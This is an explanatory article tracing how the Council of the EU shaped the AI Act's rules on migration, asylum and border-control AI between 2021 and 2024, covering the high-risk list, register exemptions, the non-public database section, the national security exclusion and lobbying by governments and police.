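# The Council of the European Union and the AI Act's rules on migration and border control

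## The Commission's 2021 proposal and how the Council takes part

The Artificial Intelligence Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. It bans a few uses and allows others only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Much of the software that authorities use on migrants, asylum seekers and travellers must meet such requirements, including systems that score visa applicants for risk. Most of the Act's special terms for these systems favour the authorities. Border and asylum systems are registered in a closed part of an otherwise largely public EU database, and AI inside the EU's shared border and police databases can have until the end of 2030 to comply. The member states worked on these terms through the Council of the European Union (the Council), where their ministers negotiate and adopt EU law together with the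 European Parliament. However, some of this special treatment was already in the first draft, before the Council became involved.

### How the EU makes a law of this kind

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Council and the Parliament each work out their changes to it, and the law passes only when both accept the same text. They usually agree on that text in trilogues, closed negotiations between the two and the Commission. Before trilogues start, the Council normally agrees on a common position, called the general approach. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022, the Parliament voted on its position in June 2023, and the two reached a deal that December.

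Officials from the 27 governments go through a proposal article by article in a working party, and the country that holds the Council's six-month presidency rewrites the text as objections come in. Ministers do little of the drafting. The AI Act went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, not to one of the Council's groups on migration or policing. The working party began discussing it between April and June 2021, under Portugal's presidency, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that later put the general approach before ministers. Governments also comment in writing. In a Council of the European Union (2021) table with a deadline of 26 October 2021, Belgium asked something as basic as whether the user, the developer or the supplier has to reduce a risk.

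The working party's text then goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, which tries to settle what the officials could not and prepares the ministers' decision. Ministers can adopt a position with the votes of 15 of the 27 states if those states represent 65% of the EU's population, so no single government has a veto. In the Parliament, the committee on the internal market and the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs led the work jointly.

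### What the proposal regulated, and whom

In its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the European Commission sorted AI systems by intended purpose into unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk. Article 5 listed the banned uses: manipulating people with subliminal techniques, or exploiting their age or disability, in ways likely to harm them; social scoring by public authorities; and, with exceptions, police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification (live facial recognition, for example) in public places. None of these bans dealt specifically with migration control. The Commission also proposed a duty to tell people when they were dealing with chatbots, deepfakes and a few other systems.

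A high-risk system may be used only if it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products such as machinery or medical devices. The others are listed in Annex III, which the Commission divided into eight areas. Point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control.

A body's duties depend on its role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer (the drafts call it the "user") uses the system. If a company sells a passport-checking tool to a border police force, the company is the provider and the force is the deployer. A force that builds its own tool and uses it is both provider and deployer.

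The proposal placed most obligations on providers. Before a system went into use, its provider had to prepare technical documentation, set up quality management, carry out a conformity assessment (a check of the system against the requirements) and enter the system in a register. Providers would do this assessment themselves for almost all Annex III systems. The Commission wanted an outside body only for remote biometric identification, because it thought professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks these systems posed. Deployers had fewer obligations. They had to follow the provider's instructions, use relevant input data, keep logs, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider if it appeared to present a risk.

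The proposal's oversight rules were fairly lenient on border authorities. An immigration office that developed its own software would assess that software itself. A market surveillance authority would supervise the office, and Article 63 let the member state give that role to either the data protection authority or the body that already oversaw the immigration or asylum service. Article 71 let each member state decide whether, and how far, public authorities could be fined.

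### Four uses at the border

Annex III, point 7, listed four uses. *Rules on migration, asylum and border management in the AI proposal*, a set of slides by the Commission's home affairs department, DG HOME, gives examples of each. The slides have no clear date but are probably from 2021, because the civil-liberties group Statewatch reported on a very similar presentation in September of that year, in *Artificial Intelligence Act aims to decrease administrative burden on home affairs authorities*.

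- Polygraphs and similar tools, and systems that detect a person's emotional state. DG HOME's example was iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on automated lie detection for travellers. The department called the case hypothetical, since no authority applied the method in practice.
- Systems that assess the risk posed by a person who wants to enter a member state or has already done so. The risk could concern security, irregular immigration or health. One example was ETIAS, the EU's scheme of travel permits for visitors who need no visa; others were the Visa Information System and the processing of airline passenger data.
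- Systems that verify travel documents and supporting papers by checking their security features. Automatic passport gates (eGates) can use such a tool, and so can a consulate that handles visa applications. DG HOME read this item to include "breeder documents", the papers, such as birth certificates, on which states rely when they issue a passport.
- Systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and complaints about them, as regards the applicant's eligibility. Here the example was dialect recognition, i.e. software that estimates from a recording where a speaker comes from.

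The Council later struck document checks from the list, and the adopted version differs again in other respects.

Much border software fell outside point 7. The tools DG HOME considered low-risk included chatbots that inform applicants, programs that distribute cases among officials, forecasts of border crossings for staffing, and tools that search past cases for risk patterns. It argued mostly that mistakes would merely cause inconvenience. A traveller misinformed by a chatbot would "only" be disappointed when the application needed correcting, and an official who received the wrong file would pass it on.

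That is plausible for sorting files, but less so for risk patterns. DG HOME treated the search for risk indicators as low-risk and only the evaluation of an individual as high-risk, yet the indicators determine whom officers pick out. DG HOME acknowledged this effect for a related tool that rates countries and travel routes, saying that if the tool works badly, officers will check people on the wrong routes.

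### Why border AI needed special care

The Commission gave its reasons in recital 39, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's provisions. It wrote that people subject to migration and border AI are often in a particularly vulnerable position and depend on the outcome of the authorities' actions. For that reason, the Commission considered it "particularly important" that these systems be accurate, non-discriminatory and transparent, and it named the rights at stake, including international protection, privacy, non-discrimination and good administration. Its current guidance on the Act repeats this passage almost unchanged.

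Article 7 lists the criteria for adding new systems to Annex III, which, according to recital 32, the Commission had also used for the original entries. They include whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome, whether there is an imbalance of power or knowledge between them and the deployer, how easily the outcome can be reversed, and whether existing law offers effective redress. An asylum seeker is vulnerable on most of these criteria. She cannot take her claim to an office that doesn't use the software, and a wrong refusal may send her back to the country she fled.

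In recital 38, the Commission warned that police use of AI systems could harm the right to a remedy and the rights of defence if the systems were not sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented. Recital 39, which covers migration and border control, does not mention the difficulty of contesting a decision, though the concern seems to apply at least as much there. The legal scholar Niovi Vavoula argues in Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024) that it matters more at borders, because migration decisions leave officials wide discretion and foreigners start from a weaker position than EU citizens. She adds that someone who does not know how an authority reached its decision cannot meaningfully challenge it as discriminatory.

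Recital 41 states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make it lawful under other EU or national law, and gives polygraphs and emotion detection as examples. An authority that wanted to use a lie detector at the border would still have needed a legal basis in other law.

### The register as first proposed

Under Article 51, a provider had to register each Annex III system in a new EU database before putting it on the market or into service. The Commission would run the database, and Article 60 made all of its contents public. The Commission expected authorities, deployers and "other interested people" to use the entries to check whether a system complied with the rules.

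Annex VIII of the proposal listed what providers had to enter, including their name and contact details, the system's intended purpose, the member states where it was available, and a copy of the declaration that it conformed to the Act. Item 11 was the electronic instructions for use, which providers were not to submit for systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, asked for this exception to be removed as early as August 2021, in its *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act*.

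The exception matters because the instructions would have contained the most useful information. Article 15 required providers to declare a system's accuracy there, along with the measures used to establish it. Recital 47 called for clear information to accompany a system, including on possible risks of discrimination. So the public could have learned from the register that a dialect recognition tool existed and who had made it, but not how often it was wrong. This fits poorly with a recital that describes accuracy and transparency as particularly important for these systems.

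Recital 69, which deals with the database, gives no reason for the exception, but DG HOME did. It listed among the Commission's objectives in home affairs special procedures under which police and border authorities would reveal less about their AI, to keep investigations secret and protect public security. This argument has some merit, because a forger who knows which security features a document checker examines can concentrate on those. It is much weaker for the error rate of a tool that assesses asylum seekers' speech, and the exception did not distinguish between the two cases.

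Similarly, under Article 70, an immigration or asylum authority that was itself the provider would keep the technical documentation on its premises, and only supervisory staff with the appropriate security clearance could see it.

The register also had a gap in all sectors because only providers had to register. An entry would show that a product was available in a country, but not which authority had bought it or what for. The Council later extended the duty to certain public bodies that use high-risk systems, but the adopted Act made the entries for border systems non-public.

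### The civil-society statement of November 2021

In November 2021 EDRi, Access Now, the migrants' rights network PICUM and seven other organisations critical of the proposal published a joint statement addressed to the Council, the Parliament and the national governments. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* reproduces the statement and puts the number of supporting organisations at 115 (the statement itself has 114).

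The organisations' main demand on migration was a new ban on AI that profiles or risk-assesses people for immigration enforcement "in a manner that restricts the right to seek asylum" or prejudices the fairness of migration procedures. Statewatch's summary omits this qualification and describes a ban on profiling and risk assessment in immigration control generally, which would have covered the whole second item of point 7. Under the statement's narrower wording, a government could have argued that routine screening of tourists fell outside the ban. The organisations also demanded a ban on emotion recognition with no such limit, which would have removed most of the first item from the high-risk list. They also wanted to add predictive analytics of migration to Annex III, that is, some of the forecasting that DG HOME regarded as harmless.

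They objected that if only providers made entries in the register, it would not show who was using a system, where or for what purpose, as Articles 51 and 60 confirm. They proposed requiring deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment and to register every deployment before it began, including its context and purpose, the groups of people it would affect and the results of the assessment.

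The statement was also right that the duty to inform people was inconsistent. Article 52 required deployers to tell travellers when an emotion recognition system was being used on them, but not when a system rated them as a security risk, although both systems were high-risk under point 7. The organisations asked for notification in every high-risk case, and for rights to an explanation and a remedy.

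Finally, they called for deleting Article 83's exemption for AI in the EU's large-scale IT systems, which they wrote had no reasonable justification. According to DG HOME's slides, the Commission had a practical reason for the exemption. It did not want the Act to delay the new border and security databases.

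## How the Council formed its position, 2021 to 2022

The Commission had wanted providers to enter every border system in the public register and leave out only the instructions for use. By December 2022 the Council wanted these systems kept out of the register entirely. The governments had left the duty to register almost unchanged for the first year of drafting. The exemptions for migration authorities date from September and October 2022, when the Czech Republic held the presidency.

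### The Slovenian and French drafts

Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, wrote the first compromise text. It covered only Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, so it included the bans and the high-risk list but not the register. The working party received it on 30 November 2021 and discussed it in detail on 11 January 2022, after France had taken over the presidency. France redrafted the remaining articles in instalments and put everything together in the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 15 June.

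The French presidency also revised provisions on justice and home affairs throughout the text. On 7 April 2022 the governments' telecoms attachés in Brussels examined these changes with their justice and home affairs colleagues. The file formally stayed with the telecoms working party, but by that spring home affairs officials were also working on it.

France's June draft did not yet exempt border authorities from registering as users of AI. Article 51 still required only providers to register, so border and asylum authorities needed no exemption as users. A company that sold them a high-risk system had to register it, as did an authority that had built its own.

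The French draft also loosened the Commission's text by adding an exception to deployers' duty to tell people when emotion recognition is used on them. The exception applied to systems that the law permits in criminal investigations, and by November 2022 it also covered detecting and preventing offences. Where irregular entry is a crime, a border force might have relied on it to avoid telling travellers.

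### The Czech presidency

The Czech presidency began with a debate on 5 July 2022 about four open questions, including whether to exclude national security from the Act. For each question, it chose the option with the widest support among the governments, according to a Council note of 23 September. The second compromise text followed on 15 July. The Council's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act*, a table for governments' comments, shows that by then recital 9 stated that "publicly accessible" spaces should not include border control areas. The proposed ban on live facial recognition by police applied only to publicly accessible spaces, so it would not have covered passport control areas.

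The third compromise text, of 23 September 2022, was the first to require public authorities that use high-risk systems to register. The presidency said the duty applied to "certain users". Four weeks later it announced that authorities in charge of critical infrastructure would "also" be exempt. It did not list border or asylum authorities as a new exemption, although the final text exempts them, so they had most likely been exempt since the duty was introduced in September.

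The September draft also protected sensitive operational data, meaning data on criminal investigations whose disclosure could jeopardise proceedings. In six articles, the presidency exempted law enforcement authorities from disclosing it. By November, two of these articles also covered border control, immigration and asylum authorities. Both concern regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test AI under a regulator's supervision, and allow operational data to be left out of published reports. But only law enforcement authorities could withhold operational data under the duty to tell a provider about serious incidents.

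After the September meetings, the presidency asked the governments to comment in writing on the points they felt most strongly about. It used these comments and bilateral talks to draft the fourth compromise text of 19 October 2022. A Council summary of that draft lists the main gains for migration authorities. Providers of certain systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control no longer had to register themselves or their products, which the presidency called a "full exemption". They did not have to register real-world tests of such systems either. The presidency also extended an exception from the rule that two people must verify a biometric match.

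The working party discussed this draft on 25 October and 8 November. Coreper, the ambassadors' committee, approved the final version unanimously on 18 November and sent it unchanged to the ministers, who adopted it as the general approach on 6 December.

### Registration, testing and the high-risk list

Article 51(1) of the general approach exempted providers of border systems from registration. Article 51(2) exempted border control, immigration and asylum authorities, and anyone acting on their behalf, from registering as users. If a company had sold dialect recognition software to an asylum office, neither the company nor the office would have appeared in the database. A welfare office that used AI to assess benefit claims, however, would have had to register itself and select the system it intended to use.

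The exemption from registration was broader than necessary to keep information from the public. According to recital 69, the database was also meant to make the work of the Commission and the member states easier. Without any entries, supervisors would have had no common list of the AI systems used at Europe's borders. The adopted Act replaces the full exemption with a non-public section of the database, which at least some supervisors can see.

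Article 54a allowed providers to test high-risk systems on real people before putting them on the market, outside any sandbox. The provider had to send a plan to the market surveillance authority, which had 30 days to object. A test could last up to 12 months. Participants had to give informed consent and could withdraw at any time. It also had to be possible to disregard or reverse the system's recommendations. Providers had to register the test in the EU database under a unique number, unless they were testing border or asylum systems.

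The Council waived the consent requirement for law enforcement if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but it made no such exception for immigration or asylum offices. Consent still protects an asylum seeker less than most people, because it is hardly free if the office that runs the test also decides on her application. Article 54b required the provider to give each participant the test's unique number, but the Council's text provided no substitute for tests that are never registered and therefore have no number.

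The Council also removed the verification of travel documents from the high-risk list, along with two police uses (deepfake detection and crime analytics). Its note to ministers lists these deletions but gives no reason for them. Under this change, a tool that checks passports for forgery would not have had to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight, and the adopted Act also leaves such checks off the list. One argument for the deletion is that an officer can usually examine a suspicious passport by hand, but a false alarm may still make a traveller miss her flight or damage an asylum seeker's credibility.

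A further change, in Article 6(3), would have exempted systems listed in any area of Annex III from high-risk status if their output was "purely accessory" to the decision. The Commission would have specified later what this meant. Many migration tools only advise an official, so whether they counted as high-risk would have depended largely on that definition.

### Two people for a biometric match

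When a camera system compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist, a wrong match may lead to an arrest. The Commission had therefore proposed that deployers act on such a match only after at least two people had verified it. The Council kept the rule and made it fairly easy to follow. Under recital 48, both people could work for the same authority, one of them could be the operator, and an automatic record of their checks in the system's logs could be enough.

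The October draft extended the existing exception to law enforcement and immigration authorities. In the general approach, the rule in Article 14(5) does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law "considers" it disproportionate. A border force needs such a law to use the exception, but its own member state can pass one, and the article sets no criteria for what is disproportionate.

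The exception remained after the negotiations with the Parliament, and Article 14(5) of the adopted Act contains it in nearly the same words. The main addition is to the rule itself, which now requires the two people to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The exception has limited effect because the rule covers only remote biometric identification. The rule never applied to an eGate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport. The October draft also put the word "remote" back into the definition, partly to make clear that the definition excludes fingerprint identification systems. The exception therefore matters mostly for cameras that identify people at a distance, for example in a port or along a border.

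### The national security exclusion

The Commission's proposal excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The Council extended this exclusion to defence and national security. In its note to ministers, it relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states, and on the operational needs of work in these areas.

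Under the Council's text, whether the Act applies depends on a system's purpose, "regardless of the type of entity" that uses it. If a border force uses a face recognition tool for its checks and an intelligence service uses the same tool to look for foreign spies, the Act applies only to the border checks. A provider that sells a tool for both purposes has to comply. A system made for national security also comes under the Act if an authority uses it for ordinary policing, even temporarily.

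This works for clear cases, but migration control has many unclear ones. Recital -12a puts "public security" inside the Act and national security outside it, but does not define the boundary between them. Under Annex III, assessing the "security risk" posed by someone who enters a member state is a high-risk use. An interior ministry that screens asylum seekers for links to terrorism could describe the screening as either public or national security. It could claim the national security exclusion even if its ordinary asylum officers did the screening, because the exclusion does not depend on the type of body involved.

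Article 2(3) of the adopted Act is narrower on its face. It excludes systems only where, and in so far as, they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, and provides that the Act does not affect the member states' competences in national security. The word "exclusively" makes it harder to exempt a border system by pointing to a secondary security purpose, but leaves open which purposes count as national security. Recital 24 keeps the Council's rule that the Act does not apply when security bodies use an otherwise regulated system for their own purposes. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in policing and border control, identifies the scope of the Article 2(3) exclusion as one of the points on which the Act appears to clash with existing EU law. Statewatch expects substantial litigation over such conflicts.

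### Who pushed for the exemptions

The Council's own papers show that the governments wanted the national security exclusion. The presidency put the question to them in July and followed the majority. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, a news report on the Coreper meeting of 18 November, also attributes the exclusion to "a number of Member States", without naming any.

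The evidence on the register points to Germany. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, published *How the German government decided not to protect people against the risks of AI* on the day the ministers met. Citing the news service Tagesspiegel Background, it wrote that Germany had called for looser requirements in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, and that the October draft with its exemptions followed soon after. Its sources in the German government and parliament said the demand came from the interior ministry, then led by the Social Democrat Nancy Faeser. AlgorithmWatch saw this as a breach of the governing parties' coalition agreement.

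This is reasonable evidence of what Germany wanted, though it rests on a press report and unnamed sources. It is weaker evidence that Germany caused the change, because the presidency had asked every government for its strongest points before writing the October draft, and other governments may have made the same request as Germany. The unanimous vote in Coreper shows only that no government thought the exemptions worth opposing at that stage.

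The police also lobbied. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention, a meeting of senior police officers, publicly called for specific exemptions for police forces. Statewatch describes this as the public side of a larger, secret effort, and says the French authorities played a key role in weakening the Act's safeguards. The statement is evidence of what the police chiefs asked for, but little evidence that they influenced the Council's position. France had already taken its home affairs changes to the attachés in April, and its June draft still required providers of police systems to register.

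Senior police officers from the member states set up the European Clearing Board, an informal group that works with Europol's Innovation Lab. The group made the stronger claim that its lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act", according to a document that Statewatch obtained. The document mentions remote biometrics, fingerprinting and the mandatory publication of AI systems that police forces use or develop.

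The claim is plausible, at least for policing, because the list fits the drafts well. In October 2022 the presidency put fingerprint identification outside the definition of remote biometrics and exempted providers of police systems from the register. But lobbyists have an incentive to overstate their success, and no Council document credits the group. The claim also explains less about asylum and visa systems, which the quoted passage does not mention. These may have benefited because interior ministries are often responsible for both police and migration, but none of the sources establishes this.

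### The Council's reasons and the objections

The Council of the European Union gave two reasons for the exemptions in its note to ministers. It wanted an "appropriate level of flexibility" for law enforcement authorities that use high-risk AI, and to keep sensitive operational data confidential. Both reasons concern law enforcement. The Council gave none for immigration or asylum authorities, although the exemptions cover them too. In this summary, it discussed the register only under the heading of transparency, where it said that certain public authorities would now have to register but did not mention that providers of border systems no longer had to.

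Confidentiality is a good reason to keep details of an investigation out of published reports, but it does not justify leaving a system out of the register, because the entries the Commission had proposed contained no data about particular cases. There may be reason to hide the existence of some surveillance tools from smugglers, but there is little reason to hide the existence of software that helps decide asylum applications.

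AlgorithmWatch argued that standards should be particularly high in these areas because the people affected are less able to defend themselves, often already face discrimination, and can lose their freedom through a state decision. It also wanted the register to show how authorities use a system, because the risks in practice can be much greater than the provider's description suggests. The Council accepted this second proposal for most public authorities but rejected it for those whose decisions AlgorithmWatch considered the most serious.

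AlgorithmWatch overstated one of its criticisms when it wrote that the Act would not apply where member states "allude to" their national security. For this exemption to apply under the Council's text, the system actually had to serve national security purposes. But Article 2(3) set up no procedure for checking a government's claim, so the difference might often have been small in practice.

In December 2022 more than 160 organisations and 29 individuals signed a joint statement on migration drafted by Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab. It appears in Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*. The signatories demanded that authorities register their use of AI in migration, asylum and border management, and opposed any "carve-outs" from transparency for police and migration authorities. They also wanted the Act to cover the EU's large-scale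 databases, which the Council, like the Commission, largely exempted.

The organisations asked for more bans than the civil-society statement of November 2021 had. They dropped that statement's qualifications to the ban on automated risk assessment and profiling of migrants, and described such systems as "inherently discriminatory". That description is convincing for a tool that scores people by nationality, but less so for one that flags an applicant's own earlier visa overstay. They also wanted to ban remote biometric identification at borders and around detention facilities, and forecasts used to stop people from moving. They wanted other migration forecasts, and surveillance with drones or thermal cameras, to be classified as high-risk.

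The organisations wanted mobile fingerprint scanners on the high-risk list because officers who use them for identity checks may select people by skin colour. But the Council had just clarified that its definition of remote biometric identification, the only biometric use on its high-risk list, excluded fingerprint identification.

The Council partly met one demand, the right to a remedy. A new Article 63(11) allowed anyone with reason to suspect an infringement to complain to the market surveillance authority. The Council did not add a right to an explanation, which the organisations had also requested. An asylum seeker would have struggled to use the right to complain, because the Council's text did not require the asylum office to tell her that it had used AI on her application. The text also kept the system out of the register where her lawyer might have looked.

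## The 2023 bargain and the non-public register

The Council entered the trilogues wanting no register entries for border systems, while the European Parliament wanted public entries, in some respects more detailed than the Commission had proposed. Under the compromise, providers and authorities must register these systems, but only the Commission and certain supervisors can read the entries.

### What the Parliament asked for

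The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in border management, policing, workplaces and schools.

The European Parliament's amendments in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) kept document checks on the high-risk list, although the Council had removed them. The amendments also added border systems that detect, recognise or identify people, and systems that forecast migration movements and border crossings. Civil-society groups had demanded a ban on risk assessments of individual migrants, but the Parliament left these as high-risk, along with polygraphs.

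Public authorities would have had to register every use of a high-risk system, with no exemption for migration. Each entry would have stated the system's purpose, where and for how long the authority used it, who oversaw it and who was responsible for the decisions. It would also have included a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer examines how its use of a system may affect people's rights. Providers would have added a basic explanation of the system's logic.

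The Parliament also deleted the item on instructions for use, so no provider in any sector would have filed them. This ended the special treatment of border systems that EDRi had objected to, but it kept the accuracy figures out of the register.

### The December trilogue

The final session, in December 2023, lasted more than 30 hours. In *The Member States’ Wish List*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Henning published a text that the Council presented during the talks. Notes beside many provisions show who proposed the wording and whether the two sides agreed on it.

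The note on the register reads "Commission compromise proposal". Under this proposal, public authorities would register their use of high-risk systems, but entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control would go into a secure non-public section. The non-public section therefore probably came from the Commission, not from the governments, although the Council put it forward. The notes include no reason for it.

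The Parliament won one of its two additions to the high-risk list. The Council's text included the detection and identification of people, in wording that the Commission had based on the Parliament's proposal, but made an exception for verifying travel documents. It left out migration forecasts, proposed deleting document checks, and limited the ban on emotion recognition to workplaces and education. The adopted Act follows the Council's text on all these points. The Council's text would also have dropped polygraphs from the migration list because the biometrics entry supposedly covered them, but the adopted Act lists them again.

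### What the governments said in Coreper

For the journalists' network Investigate Europe, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and spoke to people who had attended the negotiations. The minutes they quote show broad resistance to wider bans:

- On 18 November 2022 France insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments supported it at a later meeting.
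- On 29 November 2023 Denmark argued that a ban should be proportionate and apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar line.
- In late November 2023 France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted to let police use live facial recognition for more types of crime.
- At the same meeting Greece "demanded an explicit exclusion" of prisons and border zones from any ban.

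These minutes are good evidence of what the governments wanted. The claim that France "strategically engineered" the amendments is the reporters' interpretation, and the minutes they quote do not show why the Parliament's negotiators gave way. The article relies on an anonymous official for its account of the final night. The official recalled winning a rule that an independent national authority would authorise "every product". That recollection is hard to reconcile with the adopted Act, under which most providers assess their own systems. None of the quoted positions concerns the register.

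Greece got much of what it asked for, but the minutes don't show that its demand was the reason. The Council's drafts had already treated border control areas as outside "publicly accessible" spaces in July 2022, and recital 19 of the adopted Act likewise excludes "prisons or border control". The ban on live facial recognition therefore doesn't apply at a crossing point. It can apply in a nearby street or forest, but only when the technology is used for law enforcement. A border force that scans faces there purely for immigration control seems to fall outside the ban, though its system would still be high-risk.

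### The adopted high-risk list

Point 7 of Annex III now covers systems that public authorities or EU bodies, or others acting on the authorities' behalf, are meant to use for the following purposes, in so far as the law permits such use:

- (a) as polygraphs or similar tools;
- (b) to assess a risk, such as a security, irregular-migration or health risk, posed by a person who intends to enter or has entered a member state;
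- (c) to help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits and related complaints, including the reliability of evidence;
- (d) to detect, recognise or identify people in migration, asylum or border control, except for verifying travel documents.

Emotion recognition moved to point 1, on biometrics. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the list. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance company's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a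 public help site, gives the same examples as the draft in *Migration, asylum and border control management*. The guidelines are not binding law, but supervisors will probably start from them.

A risk-assessment system counts as high-risk if it produces a score or flag for an individual. DG HOME had regarded the search for risk patterns as low-risk, and the guidelines still exclude analysis that yields only aggregate figures, such as forecasts of arrivals, from the high-risk category. But if one program calculates overstay rates by route and another applies them to named travellers, the Commission treats the two as a single high-risk system.

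The guidelines are less convincing on vehicles, because they draw a distinction that passengers may not notice. They classify a system as high-risk if it alerts guards to a named traveller because her journey took unusually long, but not if it sends the whole car to a second lane for the same reason, even if guards then routinely check the passengers.

The guidelines also restore some of the document checks that the Council deleted. A forgery detector at a passport booth falls outside point 7(d), but the same detector falls under 7(c) when an official uses it to decide on an asylum or visa application. The Commission places facial recognition at crossing points under 7(d), along with drones, surveillance towers and satellite imagery that alert patrols to people approaching. It excludes systems used only for search and rescue.

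Some listed uses can still avoid high-risk status. The Council's exemption for "purely accessory" output became Article 6(3), which exempts, for example, narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. Transcribing an asylum interview would normally qualify, but rating an applicant's risk would not, because the exemption never applies to profiling of individuals. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. Maggiore and colleagues quote an internal paper by the Parliament's legal service that criticised the "high level of subjectivity" this leaves to companies.

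### Who registers and who can look

The duties to register are in the European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024), part of the adopted Act. Providers must register themselves and their Annex III systems before putting them on the market or into service. They must also register systems they have exempted under Article 6(3). Public authorities, and anyone acting on their behalf, must register as deployers, select the system and record its use. (Critical infrastructure has separate rules.)

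Article 49(4) places an entry in the non-public section if the system falls under point 1, 6 or 7 of Annex III and is in the area of law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control. Only the Commission and the national market surveillance authorities named in Article 74(8) have access, and recital 131 limits each authority to its own national section.

Suppose an asylum agency buys a tool that rates applicants as security risks:

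1. The tool falls under point 7(b). It profiles individuals, so the company that sells it cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption.
2. The company checks the tool against the Act's requirements itself and registers it in the closed section.
3. The agency assesses the effects on fundamental rights and registers as a deployer, with a link to the company's entry.
4. The national supervisor and the Commission can see both entries. The applicant, her lawyer and journalists cannot.

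The third step is awkward in practice because Article 49(4) gives the agency no access to the closed section. Article 26(8) forbids a public authority to use a system if it finds that the provider has not registered the system, so the agency would presumably have to ask the provider for the link and rely on the provider's word.

### What goes into the entries

Annex VIII lists what providers and deployers must file. The table compares the asylum agency with an ordinary public body, such as a welfare office, whose entries would be public.

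| Item in Annex VIII | Welfare office | Asylum agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Filed by the provider (Section A)** | | |
| 1. Provider's name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Details of anyone filing on its behalf | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Details of its authorised representative, if any | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Trade name and reference for tracing the system | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Intended purpose, and the functions the system supports | Yes | Yes |
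| 6. Data used and operating logic, in brief | Yes | No |
| 7. Status, e.g. in service or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Details of an outside assessor's certificate, if any | Yes | No |
| 9. Copy of that certificate | Yes | No |
| 10. Member states where the system is available | Yes | Yes |
| 11. Declaration of conformity | Yes | No |
| 12. Instructions for use | Yes | No |
| 13. Link to further information | Optional | No |
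| **Filed by the deployer (Section C)** | | |
| 1. Deployer's name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Details of the person filing on its behalf | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Link to the provider's entry | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment | Yes | No |
| 5. Summary of the data protection impact assessment, if required | Yes | No |

The closed entries identify the system and its user but contain little that would help anyone judge either. The missing rights assessment matters less to the supervisor than to the public, because Article 27 separately requires the agency to send the supervisor the results. But the supervisor has to request the technical documentation to learn the system's operating logic. Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving that logic out of the entries, since the public cannot read the closed section anyway. The best remaining argument is that a leak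 would do less damage if the database held less.

Item 12 also still contains the Commission's 2021 exception for border systems, which has become redundant because Article 49(4) excludes the whole item.

The gaps are more serious for systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3). Section B of Annex VIII requires the provider to file the condition it relies on and a short summary of its grounds, but Article 49(4) drops both for border systems. The supervisor can see that a company considers its interview software harmless, but has to ask the company for its reasons. For tests under real-world conditions, the non-public entry omits the summary of the test plan, although the supervisor receives the plan itself.

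### Who supervises

The closed register's usefulness depends on the supervisors who read it, and the adopted Act has stricter rules on who they can be than the Commission's proposal did. Under Article 74(8), the market surveillance authority for migration systems must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the independence conditions in the EU's directive on police data protection. A member state cannot choose a body simply because it already oversees the immigration service, as the proposal would have allowed.

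Under Article 74(9), the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU bodies such as the border agency Frontex. But Article 49(4) grants access to the closed section of the register only to the Commission and the national authorities referred to in Article 74(8). Read literally, it gives Frontex's supervisor no access, which looks like a drafting oversight. Equality bodies and other fundamental rights authorities do not have access either. Article 77 lets them request documentation about a system, but they first need to know that the system exists.

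Providers of point 7 systems assess conformity themselves. If a system also falls under the biometrics entry, Article 43(1) still lets its provider choose self-assessment, provided it has fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards. The European Commission overstates the rule in its draft guidelines, where it writes that a third party must assess such systems. When an immigration or asylum authority's system is assessed externally, the market surveillance authority carries out the assessment. This keeps sensitive details away from private certifiers, but the market surveillance authority may later have to investigate a system it approved itself.

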